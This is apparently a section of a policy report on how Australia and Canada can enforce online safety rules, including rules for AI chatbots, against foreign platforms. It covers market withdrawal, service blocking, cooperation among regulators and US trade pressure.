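Most readers did not notice the ban. Parker and colleagues found that 22% of Canadians knew about it and saw no sign that people were getting their news elsewhere. *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 1,518 people in which 41% of Facebook users and 26% of Instagram users knew. Among those who knew, 45% now visited news sites directly and 36% used a news app, while about a quarter had changed nothing or disengaged from news. People who know about the ban are probably more interested in news than most, so these figures likely overstate how well the public adapted.

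The ban may also have lowered the quality of what people see. Gulf Times' *Facebook news block leads to political risks* reports that unreliable sources' share of engagement rose from 2.2% to 6.9% in the 90 days after the ban began. The share would rise by about that much if engagement with reliable sources fell by 70% and nothing else changed, so people may not have read more unreliable material.

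After Meta removed news in Canada, Canadians still discussed politics on Facebook, partly by posting screenshots of articles, and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When journalism is turned off* found no loss of user engagement. Removing news was legal, and Canada could not make Meta carry it.

The ban was still in force in early December 2026. Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, said in November that it would "very likely" end through trade talks with the United States. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026) cites a Politico report that the two sides had been close to agreement before the trade talks collapsed in August. Under the reported deal, Meta would have restored news, sought commercial deals with publishers and funded two positions at the Canadian Journalism Collective, which distributes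 Google's money, in return for an exemption from the Act. Culture minister Marc Miller would not discuss the report. Earlier that month he had said that the Act and a related streaming law "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would", according to MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026). On 2 December Unifor, a union that represents media workers, urged him to reject an exemption (*Standing up for the Online News Act*).

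### Why a company may prefer to leave

Cost alone does not explain Meta's decision. The Canadian government estimated in 2023 that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year, less than 0.1% of its worldwide revenue of US$135 billion. Meta had more to fear from other countries copying the law, as Canada had copied Australia's.

The first section's formula can include the fear of setting a precedent. Let r be the chance that other countries adopt the same rule, and L what the rule would cost the company there. Obeying then costs C + rL instead of C. The small companion app from the earlier examples would spend A$300,000 on complying to keep a market worth A$400,000, so it stays. If it also sees a 10% chance that the rule will spread and cost it A$2 million elsewhere, the expected cost of obeying rises to A$500,000 and it leaves. Leaving a smaller market to avoid the precedent costs a company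 less.

A threat to withdraw can also be a bluff. In January 2021 Google threatened to remove its search engine from Australia over a similar proposed law on paying for news, but it stayed. Facebook (now Meta) did block news there that February, then restored it about a week later after the government agreed to amend the bill. It went on to sign deals with publishers, which it announced in 2024 it would not renew. The threat worked better for Meta in Canada because it could drop a single feature and keep the rest of its business.

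Meta's removal of news defeated the purpose of a law meant to fund journalism, but withdrawal is often less of a defeat for a safety regulator. A companion app that leaves rather than check users' ages stops reaching most children, which serves the regulator's aim. The country loses more when a useful general assistant leaves.

Companies have kept AI products out of some markets while arguing with regulators. In July 2024 Meta suspended its generative AI tools in Brazil after the data protection authority barred it from training its models on Brazilians' posts. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and let them object, and Meta's AI assistant launched there in October. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of Canada until February 2024. Google was fighting Canada's Online News Act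 at the time, though its reasons may have included privacy rules. In the European Union, a far bigger market, Meta withheld some of its openly released AI models over what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Companies may therefore withhold products even from a large market, but the absences in Brazil and Canada were temporary.

Companies can hold back safety features in the same way. In August 2026 Meta settled an American case over teenage social media addiction for up to US$18 billion and promised protections including a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can switch off. A spokesperson said the changes were specific to the United States (Karadeglija, 2026, *New child safety measures Meta pledged in U.S. settlement*). Canadian teenagers will get them only if Meta decides to extend them or Canada requires them.

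### What a block costs

Blocking a whole service also punishes people who have done nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch points out that Brazilians lost access to discussions of forest fires and the US election, and that journalists lost a tool they used for work. Moraes withdrew the order's ban on VPN downloads but kept its daily fine of R$50,000 (about US$9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. According to Brasil de Fato, Justice Luiz Fux, who otherwise supported Moraes, objected to fining people who were not parties to the case. Brazil's bar association also criticized the fine.

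Courts normally ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Human Rights Watch doubted that Moraes had considered this, because the public decisions did not discuss users' rights. Access Now, a digital rights group that opposed the suspension, noted that the proceedings were sealed, and Global Network Initiative's *GNI Statement on Brazil's Recent Decisions on X and VPN use* called for the full court to review them. Defenders of the order can answer that the court had already tried fines and that the suspension ended as soon as X complied. These points support the block well but do little to justify fining users.

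Part of the harm from losing access to a chatbot is disrupted work. A 2023 study of Italy's ChatGPT suspension estimated that programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Its later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found that less experienced programmers briefly did more and better work, while experienced ones slowed down on routine tasks. A short block does not seem to do severe damage to an economy.

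Some users depend on companion apps. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, many users described grief, and moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide prevention services. A regulator that cuts off a companion app overnight could cause some of the harm it wants to prevent. The regulator could reduce this risk by giving users notice, a way to save their conversations and contact details for a crisis line.

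Users may also switch to something less safe. Bluesky was a reasonable substitute for X, but a teenager who loses access to a large companion app might find a smaller one with no safeguards, or install a free VPN that collects browsing data. Nobody appears to have measured this for chatbots. The risk is greatest when a regulator blocks the best-known service before less safe ones.

### How far Australian law allows it

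Australia blocks websites routinely, but only for certain kinds of material.

| Power | Who decides | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2021 | eSafety | Material showing or promoting terrorism, murder, torture, rape or kidnapping | Up to three months per notice |
| Copyright Act | Federal Court | Overseas sites mainly used for piracy | Court can weigh proportionality and the effect on others |
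| Telecommunications Act, section 313 | Government agencies, by request to internet providers | Sites involved in breaking Australian law | Help must be reasonably necessary |
| Digital Duty of Care Act | eSafety | Nudify services | Service must be mainly for fake nudes |

The closest precedent for blocking a foreign company's service is illegal gambling. Since late 2019 Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, has asked internet providers to block well over a thousand gambling sites. ACMA also reports that more than 200 services have left the market since it began enforcing stricter rules in 2017. Casinos change addresses easily, so some have probably returned under other names.

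Section 313 is the broadest of these powers because it covers laws that carry financial penalties, including the Online Safety Act. In principle, eSafety could ask providers to block a companion app whose operator had ignored a civil penalty. Under government guidelines from 2017, agencies should make such requests only in serious cases. The guidelines followed a mistake in 2013, when the corporate regulator, ASIC, tried to block a few fraud sites by IP address and cut off at least 1,200 unrelated sites. A provider might also refuse to block a lawful product with many adult users.

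eSafety has no clear power to order internet providers to block a general chatbot or a companion app. It can ask the Federal Court to order the company itself to stop serving Australians, but a company that has ignored every earlier order may ignore that one too. Any wider power would have to satisfy Australia's constitutional protection of political communication, under which courts ask whether a law burdens that communication more than its purpose justifies. A block on X would be hard to defend on that test. A block on a seven-person companion app that refuses to check ages would be much easier, particularly if it ended when the app complied.

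Canada's Bill C-34 contains no blocking power, although Canadian judges can order a block in a private copyright dispute. In 2019 the Federal Court ordered internet providers to block GoldTV, a pirate television service, and an appeal court upheld the order in 2021.

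## What do regulators gain by working together?

Regulators that cooperate gain evidence and save work, but they rarely gain new power to make a foreign company obey. Each form of cooperation also needs its own legal basis.

| Form of cooperation | What a regulator needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing confidential evidence | A statute that lifts its duty of secrecy | Section 212 of Australia's Online Safety Act |
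| Joint investigation | Its own authority over the company, and a way to share evidence | Canada and Britain on 23andMe |
| Common statement or demand | Nothing beyond its ordinary powers | The 2026 statement on age checks |
| Enforcing another country's order | A treaty or a special statute | Australia and New Zealand |

### Networks with few powers

eSafety and eight other regulators make up the Global Online Safety Regulators Network, which began in November 2022. The others come from Britain, Fiji, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovakia, South Africa and South Korea. Members must have online safety functions set by law and be independent of political and commercial interference, according to eSafety's *The Global Online Safety Regulators Network*. No American or Chinese regulator belongs, so no member has authority over the head offices of the companies that run most chatbots. Canada,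 which has no online safety regulator yet, takes part only as an observer.

Members of the Global Online Safety Regulators Network publish joint statements, compare their laws and run working groups. eSafety chaired the group behind the Network's *Supervision of Platforms* (2026), and the Department of Canadian Heritage took part. The members commit to sharing good practice on supervising platforms, but they do not promise to investigate or penalize any company together.

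eSafety also has agreements of its own. It signed one with the European Commission's digital department in June 2024 and another with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in December 2025. The agreement usually cited for Britain, from February 2024, is between the two governments rather than between eSafety and Ofcom, and it is not legally binding, according to Wiggin's *UK-Australia cooperation on online safety*. The two regulators work together mainly through a three-way group on age checks with the European Commission. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, and UK's Ofcom held first meeting* reports that the group first met on 3 February 2026 to discuss Australia's under-16 account rule. The Commission has similar agreements with Ofcom and with Brazil's data protection authority.

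Privacy regulators in dozens of countries belong to the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, founded in 2010. Some, including those of Australia and Canada, have also joined Global CAPE, an arrangement whose members can request help with a case and decline requests from others. Consumer regulators have the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, whose members include the ACCC, Canada's Competition Bureau and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

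The privacy and consumer networks run "sweeps", in which many regulators check websites and apps for the same problem at the same time. In a 2024 sweep, privacy regulators examined more than 1,000 websites and apps and found that 97% used at least one design trick that could steer people into giving up data. A sweep of companion chatbots would be cheap and could help regulators decide which services to investigate first, though each regulator would still have to bring its own case.

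### Who may hand over evidence

Australian law lets eSafety give a foreign online safety regulator information it obtained through its work, which would include a company's answers to a transparency notice. eSafety only has to be satisfied that the information will help the other regulator do its job, and it can attach conditions.

eSafety's agreements don't promise any such exchange, however. The memorandum with Ireland, published by Coimisiún na Meán (2026), cites this power but does not cover confidential information, including information about the companies the two bodies regulate. The European Commission's arrangement, released by eSafety (2024) under freedom of information law, has the same exclusion. Neither creates any legal rights or obligations. Ireland matters most here, because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. eSafety could still use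 its statutory power to send a file there, but it has no assurance of getting one back.

Australia's 2026 law seems to change information sharing within Australia more than sharing with foreign regulators. The Australian Government's September draft left the clauses on foreign regulators alone but let eSafety give information to any federal government body. Previously, eSafety could share with the police, the privacy regulator and a few others, but not the consumer regulator, the ACCC. If the final Act kept this change, eSafety could pass a companion app's answers about its failing filters to the ACCC, which could use them to show that the app's advertising was false.

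Canada's Bill C-34 is much more restrictive. Under section 120, the Digital Safety Commission could make information-sharing agreements only with federal departments and agencies, and only with the minister's approval. Sections 121 to 123 would require the commission to consult the broadcasting regulator, the privacy commissioner and the RCMP. Section 124 would let the minister demand information from the commission. None of these sections mentions a foreign regulator.

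The secrecy rules in section 114 go further. If a company designated its trade secrets and confidential business information as confidential, Commission staff could not disclose them in a way that might let someone use them to the company's detriment, as a foreign regulator preparing a fine would. Users' conversations with a chatbot would also be confidential if the operator had agreed with the user to keep them so. The Commission could disclose such material in the public interest, but only if it was relevant to a matter before the Commission itself. An employee who broke the rule could be fined up to C$5,000 for a first offence.

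Section 23.1 of PIPEDA, a Canadian privacy law, is a better model. It lets the privacy commissioner share information with foreign counterparts under a written arrangement that limits how they use it. Copying that section into C-34 would take little effort. Without it, the Commission could receive evidence from eSafety but could send back little beyond published material, and other regulators may become less willing to help a partner that can't share evidence in return.

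#### Help from the US Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could help smaller countries more than any other foreign agency, because it can compel American companies to hand over documents. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, it can share confidential files with other countries' agencies and use its investigative powers on their behalf. By 2019 it had issued more than 100 legal demands for them. In 2020 Congress extended the Act for the second time, until 30 September 2027.

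The Act covers fraud, deception and practices similar to those the FTC polices. The ACCC could therefore ask the FTC for help against an American companion app that falsely advertised itself as safe for teenagers. eSafety might get help against a service that hosts fake nudes, since the FTC enforces the American Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A case about a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence would be much harder to fit under the Act. The FTC must also consider whether helping would harm the American public interest, and it has warned American companies against weakening Americans' privacy or censoring them to satisfy foreign governments.

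Criminal investigators have a faster route. Since January 2024, an agreement with the United States has let Australian authorities demand data directly from American companies in serious criminal cases, but eSafety's civil penalty cases do not qualify.

### Joint investigations

Canada's privacy commissioner and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office announced a joint investigation of the American genetic testing company 23andMe in June 2024. Between April and September 2023, a hacker had logged in to accounts with passwords stolen from other websites, then used a feature that connects relatives to reach the data of almost seven million people. About 320,000 of them were in Canada and 155,000 in Britain. On 17 June 2025 the regulators jointly reported that the company had not required a second login step and had been slow to notice the attack. By the end of 2024 it had improved its security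 enough to end its breach of British law.

The UK's ICO fined 23andMe £2.31 million after a joint investigation with Canada's privacy commissioner. Canada gained the most from the partnership, because its commissioner had no power to impose such a penalty. The ICO could probably have reached the same result alone, though with more work. The fine was also harder to collect because 23andMe had filed for bankruptcy in the United States three months earlier.

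Canada and Australia had investigated together before. After hackers published details of about 36 million accounts from the dating site Ashley Madison in 2015, the two countries' privacy regulators jointly investigated its Toronto-based owner. They reported in August 2016, and the company signed a compliance agreement with Canada and an enforceable undertaking with Australia. That December it also settled with the FTC, which had used the SAFE WEB Act to share information with both regulators. Canadian authorities could act against the company at home, which gave it a strong reason to sign, and Australia obtained enforceable promises from a foreign company.

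Australia had no such partner against Clearview AI. Its privacy regulator and the ICO opened a joint investigation in July 2020, which led to the Australian deletion order and the British fine. Sharing the evidence made the breach easier to prove, but it did not make either decision easier to enforce, because Clearview had left both markets and had no need to return.

These cases suggest that a joint investigation works best when one partner has authority over the company in its home country, or when the company wants to cooperate. Neither condition may hold for a seven-person chatbot company in the United States. Partners can also disagree about the law even when they agree on the facts, as regulators within Canada did over OpenAI.

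### Common questions and common statements

Regulators can ask companies for the same thing without any special power. On 22 January 2026 the Network's members set out shared expectations on age checks in a position statement (Ofcom, 2026). The statement creates no binding obligations, as the law firm William Fry notes in *Age Assurance*. Another law firm, RPC, argues in *Global regulatory network signals intent with Position Statement on age assurance* that closer alignment leaves companies less room to rely on weaker rules. This is plausible for a company that already has to satisfy one strict regulator, but the argument is weak for a company that ignores all of them.

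According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Network also plans to coordinate the questions its members ask companies, so that the answers are comparable, and to agree on a common set of reasonable steps against particular harms. Both plans could help in court. A company that gave Australia and Ireland different figures for the same thing would have to explain the difference, and if both regulators published the answers, secrecy rules would not stop them from comparing the figures. A company would also find it harder to argue under Australia's duty of care that a step is impracticable if nine regulators had listed it as reasonable.

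Formal coordination can matter little in an emergency. In January 2026, the pressure on X over Grok's sexualized images came from several governments that acted within a few days of each other and needed no agreement to do so. Indonesia and Malaysia had just blocked Grok when Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and X announced worldwide limits two days later. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. In late February, about 60 privacy authorities published a joint statement on AI-generated images, asking companies to build in safeguards, make removal easy and protect children, but X had already made its main change.

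### What joint pressure is worth

Cooperation multiplies a small country's leverage only under certain conditions, which the first section's formula helps to identify. Suppose the small companion app from the earlier examples earns A$600,000 in Canada and A$1 million in Britain, and that both countries, like Australia, want age checks. Assume also that building the checks for one country costs A$300,000 and extending them to each further country costs A$50,000.

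| Situation | Cost of complying | Market at risk | Chance of cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia alone | A$300,000 | A$400,000 | 75% |
| Canada alone | A$300,000 | A$600,000 | 50% |
| Britain alone | A$300,000 | A$1 million | 30% |
| All three, same demand | A$400,000 | A$2 million | 20% |
| Australia, after the app has complied in Britain | A$50,000 | A$400,000 | 13% |

Acting together helps Australia far more than Britain, but Australia gains even more if it waits for Britain to succeed and then asks for the same thing. Both gains depend on the countries accepting the same age check. If Australia insisted on a different method, the cost of complying would rise back towards A$300,000.

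The table also assumes that each country can block or delist the app. If none of them can, the platform can ignore a joint demand as easily as one from a single country. Cooperation therefore strengthens these powers but can't replace them.

A common demand also weakens one reason a company might leave a market, the fear of setting a precedent. Once several countries have adopted a rule, the company gains much less by withdrawing from one to deter others.

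### When a larger market acts first

Smaller countries sometimes get protections without asking, because a company finds it simpler to run one version of its product everywhere. Law professor Anu Bradford calls this kind of influence by the European Union the "Brussels effect". She argues that it depends on several conditions, including a large market, strict rules and a product that is hard to vary by country.

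A design code for children's services had a similar effect in Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU. In the summer of 2021, weeks before the ICO began to enforce the code, Instagram started making new accounts for under-16s private by default, YouTube did the same for teenagers' uploads, and TikTok cut back night-time notifications for teenagers. The changes reached well beyond Britain. The timing suggests the code mattered, though the companies were also under pressure from the US Congress.

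American lawsuits have had similar effects on chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT, which it released at the end of September in many countries, including Australia and Canada. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s also applied everywhere. Neither Australia nor Canada could have obtained changes on that scale so quickly.

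Companies can also limit a change to one market. Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the European Union in 2024 because EU law required it, but kept them out of Australia and Canada. Meta's settlement over teenage addiction covers only the United States. Companies can easily switch on age checks and time limits country by country, so a smaller country can't count on getting them. A change to the underlying model is more likely to reach other countries, because companies usually train one model for all their users, but they can still add filters for particular countries.

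A change that a company makes only in a larger market can still help a regulator in a smaller one, as Clearview's concessions in Illinois helped British Columbia. Under Australia's duty of care, such a change would weaken a company's claim that the same safeguard was not reasonably practicable.

### Differences in law and the missing treaty

Cooperation is easiest where countries have similar rules, as they do on sexual images of children. Age checks for pornography are becoming another such area, because in 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them. American agencies have no comparable basis for helping Canada enforce its rules on content that foments hatred, because most of that content is lawful in the United States. Within the Network, too, some members regulate only terrorist and child abuse material, while others regulate whole services.

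Enforcing each other's orders would be the most valuable way for regulators to cooperate, but such enforcement barely exists outside the European Union and the agreement between Australia and New Zealand. No general treaty requires countries to collect each other's regulatory fines. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention makes many foreign court judgments easier to enforce, but it covers civil and commercial disputes and excludes administrative matters, defamation and privacy. It might eventually help someone who won damages from a chatbot company in Australia, if Australia and the country where they sought payment both joined. But it would not help eSafety or the Digital Safety Commission collect a penalty. eSafety's memorandum with Ireland rules out taking any dispute about it to a court or tribunal, and either regulator can leave on a month's notice.

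## How does pressure from the United States affect enforcement?

In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital companies two days after the United States broke off trade talks over it. There is no published evidence that Australia or Canada has dropped, delayed or narrowed an online safety duty because of US pressure. The pressure still affects enforcement, because it gives large American companies a reason to resist complying in the hope that the US government will get a rule changed.

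### Tariffs and trade investigations

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum against what he called overseas extortion of American companies. He told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and fines, and to examine whether European or British rules push American companies to restrict speech. That August he threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, gave "a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies", as quoted by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026).

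Washington's main legal tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. It lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), the president's chief trade negotiator, investigate foreign practices and impose tariffs if those practices are unfair to American business. According to DW, Trump has relied on it more since the Supreme Court ruled that he had exceeded his authority with his 2025 tariffs. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer indicated in April 2026 that his office had drafted possible Section 301 actions over digital barriers (Hubacker, 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). In July, the European Commission announced a fine of nearly US$1 billion on Google. Greer objected the same day in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union* (USTR, 2026), and Trump threatened to open an investigation immediately.

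The United States has treated Brazil most harshly. In July 2025 it revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, the judge who had blocked X, froze any American assets he had, and announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods. Its main complaint was the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro, but it also cited Brazil's orders to American social media companies. It lifted the sanctions on Moraes that December. A Section 301 investigation covering digital trade continued, and USTR's *Public Hearing on Proposed Responsive Action in the Section 301 Investigation* (2026) scheduled a hearing on possible penalties for July 2026. Brazil still passed a law to protect children online in September 2025, within weeks of the tariff taking effect.

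American embassies now also comment on other countries' draft safety rules. On 5 June 2026, the embassy in London published a response to a British consultation, opposing a social media ban for under-16s and recommending parental controls instead (Net Influencer, 2026). Australia received a similar response in September.

### Visas, Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Some of the pressure falls on individuals. In May 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for censoring speech that American law protects. In December it used them against five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's Digital Services Act. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

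In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, asked Australia's eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, to testify about the Online Safety Act. He accused her of zealously seeking to have content removed worldwide, a reference to disputes such as the one over the stabbing video on X. His letter was only a request, but the committee has more power over American companies. In February 2025 it subpoenaed eight technology companies for their communications with foreign governments about restricting speech. An informal email from eSafety to a platform could therefore end up in a congressional report.

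The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has pressured companies directly. In August 2025 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen, including Apple, Google's parent company and Meta, warning that they could break American law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy to satisfy a foreign government. This could apply even if the foreign rule didn't require the change and the company made it only for the convenience of having one worldwide policy.

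Ferguson's letter gives a chatbot company a reason not to extend age checks for Australian users to other countries, though it does not stop the checks in Australia. Smaller countries may therefore get fewer safeguards from companies applying larger markets' rules worldwide. But the FTC has not warned against changes that a regulator requests only for users in its own country.

American legislators have also proposed laws to shield companies and punish foreign officials. The federal No Censors on Our Shores Act, introduced in early 2025, would let the government exclude or deport foreign officials who censor Americans. Wyoming's proposed GRANITE Act would let people sue foreign governments that try to enforce censorship rules against them. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

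A shield law would change little about fines, since American courts already tend not to enforce foreign penalties. The new threat to foreign regulators would be lawsuits for damages, but a federal statute gives foreign governments broad immunity from lawsuits, and a state such as Wyoming cannot override it. Ofcom relied on immunity when 4chan sued it in Washington.

### The American case and the reply

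The US government made its fullest case against Australia's duty of care in its response to the September draft, which The Queenslander reported in *‘Censorship’: US urges overhaul to social media laws* (2026). The government argued that most of the affected platforms have their headquarters in the United States and asked Australia to exempt American platforms. On 24 November, the day before the law passed, the US ambassador, David Brat, said the law would "impose disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies relative to competitors", according to ABC News.

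The first half of this argument is correct, because Australians mostly use American services. But the Australian Department of Infrastructure says the duty applies to providers of online services to Australians, and does not mention where they are based. TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, is one of the five platforms that eSafety is investigating over the under-16 rule, and eSafety is suing Telegram, which is based in Dubai. An Australian company that launched a companion app would have the same duty. The exemption that Washington asked for would itself discriminate, because TikTok and any Australian rival would have to pay for safeguards that Instagram could skip.

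The United States also objects that vaguely defined harms and large fines will lead platforms to remove lawful speech, and that the law could become "a mechanism for viewpoint-based censorship". The Australian law firm Mallesons (2026) similarly wrote that the breadth of the duty might have a chilling effect on expression. Academics at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) were more concerned that the draft's definition of a safe online environment was too narrow. They expected it to leave out risks to elections, media freedom and fundamental rights, which the EU's law covers. Both criticisms can be right, because a duty can omit whole subjects and be unclear about the ones it includes.

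The objection that safety rules amount to censorship is stronger for social media feeds than for chatbots. Requiring a companion app to check users' ages or direct suicidal users to a crisis line doesn't restrict anyone's political opinions. The United States asked Australia to withdraw any plan to make platforms suppress content through their algorithms, and said it would probably regard such a measure as facilitating censorship. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese replied that the change would give control to users rather than governments (Jose, 2026, *US warns Australia's social media algorithm reforms risk 'facilitating censorship'*).

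The third American concern is that foreign rules can shape what Americans see. This is a fair objection to worldwide orders, such as the one in *Equustek* that an American court refused to enforce. An Australian judge accepted much of this objection in the X Corp case. The concern could also apply, less visibly, to chatbots. If a company retrained its only model to avoid a subject that Australia considers harmful, American adults would get the same refusals. But the company could instead add a filter for Australian users, and Australia's law does not require it to change the service for anyone else.

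### The tax Canada dropped

Canada's digital services tax took 3% of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users. Because the tax was retroactive, American companies expected to pay about US$2.7 billion when the first payments were due on 30 June 2025, according to The Decision Magazine. Todayville reports that Trump ended all trade talks with Canada on 27 June, citing the tax. On 29 June, Ottawa said it would rescind the tax and that talks would resume.

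Canada stood to lose far more from US tariffs than its digital services tax would raise. The Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. The United States imports roughly US$400 billion of Canadian goods a year, so a 1% tariff on all of them would come to about US$4 billion (C$5.5 billion), nearly four times the tax's annual revenue.

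A second reversal followed in 2026, when the government abandoned a requirement that streaming services such as Netflix help fund Canadian content. In *Digital Trade Alignment*, Geist (2026) treats both reversals as concessions to the United States. Both mainly involved money, which Ottawa could replace with public funds in a way it can't replace a chatbot's crisis safeguards. According to Geist (2026), Ottawa's 2026 budget put C$1.5 billion of public funds into culture and news in place of its strategy of making platforms pay.

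The concessions did not end the pressure. On 20 July 2026 Trump announced 50% tariffs on about US$20 billion of Canadian imports, according to White & Case's *Trump administration imposes 50% tariffs on certain Canadian products* (2026). On 18 August the two sides announced the outline of a deal that would include "digital trade alignment", in the words of a US Trade Representative post quoted in Appleton (2026). Nobody published what the phrase meant. The talks collapsed three days later, and the tariffs took effect. BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported that Greer blamed new Canadian demands and retreats from earlier commitments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes late clashes over rules promoting French-language films and shows online, and over American demands to dictate Canada's steel tariffs on other countries.

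The government that had dropped a tax within two days accepted large tariffs a year later, partly to protect rules on language and culture. Whether it gives way seems to depend on what Washington asks for as well as how much Washington threatens.

### Does the trade agreement limit Bill C-34?

The digital trade chapter of the Canada–United States–Mexico Agreement (CUSMA) still leaves Canada considerable room for a safety law. Four provisions matter most.

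| Provision | What it restricts | Likely effect on Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 19.17 | Holding an online service liable for harm as if it had created other people's content | Little for chatbots; open to argument for social networks |
| Article 19.16 | Demanding source code or algorithms as a condition of doing business | Little, because regulators may demand them for a specific investigation |
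| Article 19.4 | Treating another member's digital products worse than similar ones | Little, because the bill's tests are users and risk |
| Article 15.6 | Requiring a foreign service supplier to keep an office or representative office in the country | None now; possible if Canada adds a local representative duty |

Article 19.17 of CUSMA resembles section 230 in American law. It does not protect a service from liability for information that the service created, even in part. A chatbot writes its own answers, so the provider would struggle to argue that they are someone else's content. The United States would have a stronger argument about social networks, because a fine for inadequate measures against users' posts can look like liability for those posts. Canada would answer that it was penalizing the network's own failure to manage risk. It could also use the agreement's exceptions for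 measures needed to protect public morals or human life and health. This reading is an inference from the text, since no CUSMA panel appears to have ruled on the point.

Article 15.6 could become the most important article if Parliament tried to close the gaps in C-34, because the United States could argue that requiring companies to appoint a local representative amounts to forcing them to open a local office. Canada could reduce that risk by requiring only a named agent who accepts documents. A power to block services that broke the law, whatever their nationality, should raise fewer problems.

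Only governments can bring a case against Canada under these provisions, so Meta or OpenAI would have to persuade Washington to do it. The technology industry has had some success at this. Policy Options (2026) finds that submissions from the CCIA, a technology lobby group, have recently been a reliable guide to what American negotiators ask for next.

#### The 2026 review

The United States has more leverage from CUSMA's expiry date than from its wording. On 1 July 2026 the three member countries were due to say whether they wanted to extend the agreement for another 16 years. Unless all three agree, they must review it every year, and it ends in 2036. It had not been renewed by late August, when the leaders of Canada and Mexico were still calling for renewal as soon as possible, according to Steptoe. Each annual review gives the United States another chance to ask for changes to Canadian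 law, including laws that comply with the agreement.

Experts disagree about whether C-34 will be on the list. The US Trade Representative's March 2026 report on foreign trade barriers, which predates C-34, named Canada's streaming and news laws and Quebec's rules on promoting French-language content. Greer has already named discrimination against American technology companies as a Section 301 target, and trade lawyer Appleton (2026) argues in *The Rules Washington Is Writing* that Canada's planned safety rules for chatbots and social media fall into that category. Geist thought the bill's age checks were unlikely to be part of a trade deal, because Washington has tended to target laws rather than bills. If he is right, the main US pressure over C-34 will come after it passes.

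Marc Miller, the Canadian minister responsible for the bill, said in June that "kids just aren't on the bargaining table" (Van Dyk 2026). By December, according to MediaPolicy.ca, he was interested in extending the bill to large gaming platforms such as Roblox. That is consistent with his statement, since the extension would give Washington another American company to defend.

Canada also faces pressure from Europe. Geist (2026) points out in *Elbows Up With Europe Too* that the EU uses access to its market to push smaller partners towards its own digital rules. But the EU has less reason to oppose C-34, because it already has a broad online safety law.

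### Why Australia went ahead

The first public warning came in September 2026, when a White House spokesman said Trump had told trading partners not to impose "digital services taxes, fines, and other forms of extortion" on American technology companies. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, replied that Australia was a sovereign nation with a right to defend its parents and children (Cyber Daily, 2026). The Australian government said it saw no risk to its relationship with the United States (Jose, 2026, *Australia sees no threat to US ties after White House criticism*).

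Two months later, Australia's Parliament passed a tougher law than the one Washington had criticized, adding higher penalties and a right to sue. Stan (2026) reports in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that the law also kept the rule that platforms must let users switch off algorithmic feeds. The American objections did not prevent these provisions, and the Greens' votes in the Senate mattered more to the outcome.

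Trade explains part of the contrast with Canada's tax. In 2024 Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while Australia sent about 5%. Australia was also not trying to finish a trade deal that week. Its existing trade agreement with the United States has no expiry date and no equivalent of Article 19.17. But the United States has other ways to hurt Australia, which depends on it for defence.

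The kind of measure probably matters as much as the country that adopts it. Voters are more likely to accept higher prices or lost jobs in a dispute over children's safety than in one over a tax on Google. American states require age checks for pornography, and American families are suing chatbot companies, so the US government finds it harder to present child protection as an attack on the United States. One tax in Canada and one safety law in Australia are too few cases to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the measure. A tariff threat against C-34 after it passes would be a much better test.

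### What the pressure has changed

| Measure | What happened | Evidence that US pressure was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Dropped in June 2025 | Documented: Ottawa linked the decision to resuming trade talks |
| Canada's streaming payments | Dropped in June and July 2026 | Inferred from a long-standing US demand and the timing |
| Canada's Online News Act | In force; exemption for Meta under discussion | Reported to be part of the trade talks; no final result |
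| British order for access to Apple users' encrypted data | Withdrawn in August 2025; reportedly reissued for British users only | Documented by US officials, but a surveillance order |
| Australia's duty of care | Passed with higher penalties | One narrower definition; cause unknown |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | In committee | None found |

Australia's definition of content hostile to women comes closest to being a safety measure that changed after American criticism. Stan reports that the final law tightens the draft's definition. Wells said it targets material that pushes violence and harassment at children, rather than opinions about feminism. Washington had complained about vaguely defined harms, but so had the Australian opposition, and the opposition's criticism of the draft's free speech safeguards is enough to explain the change.

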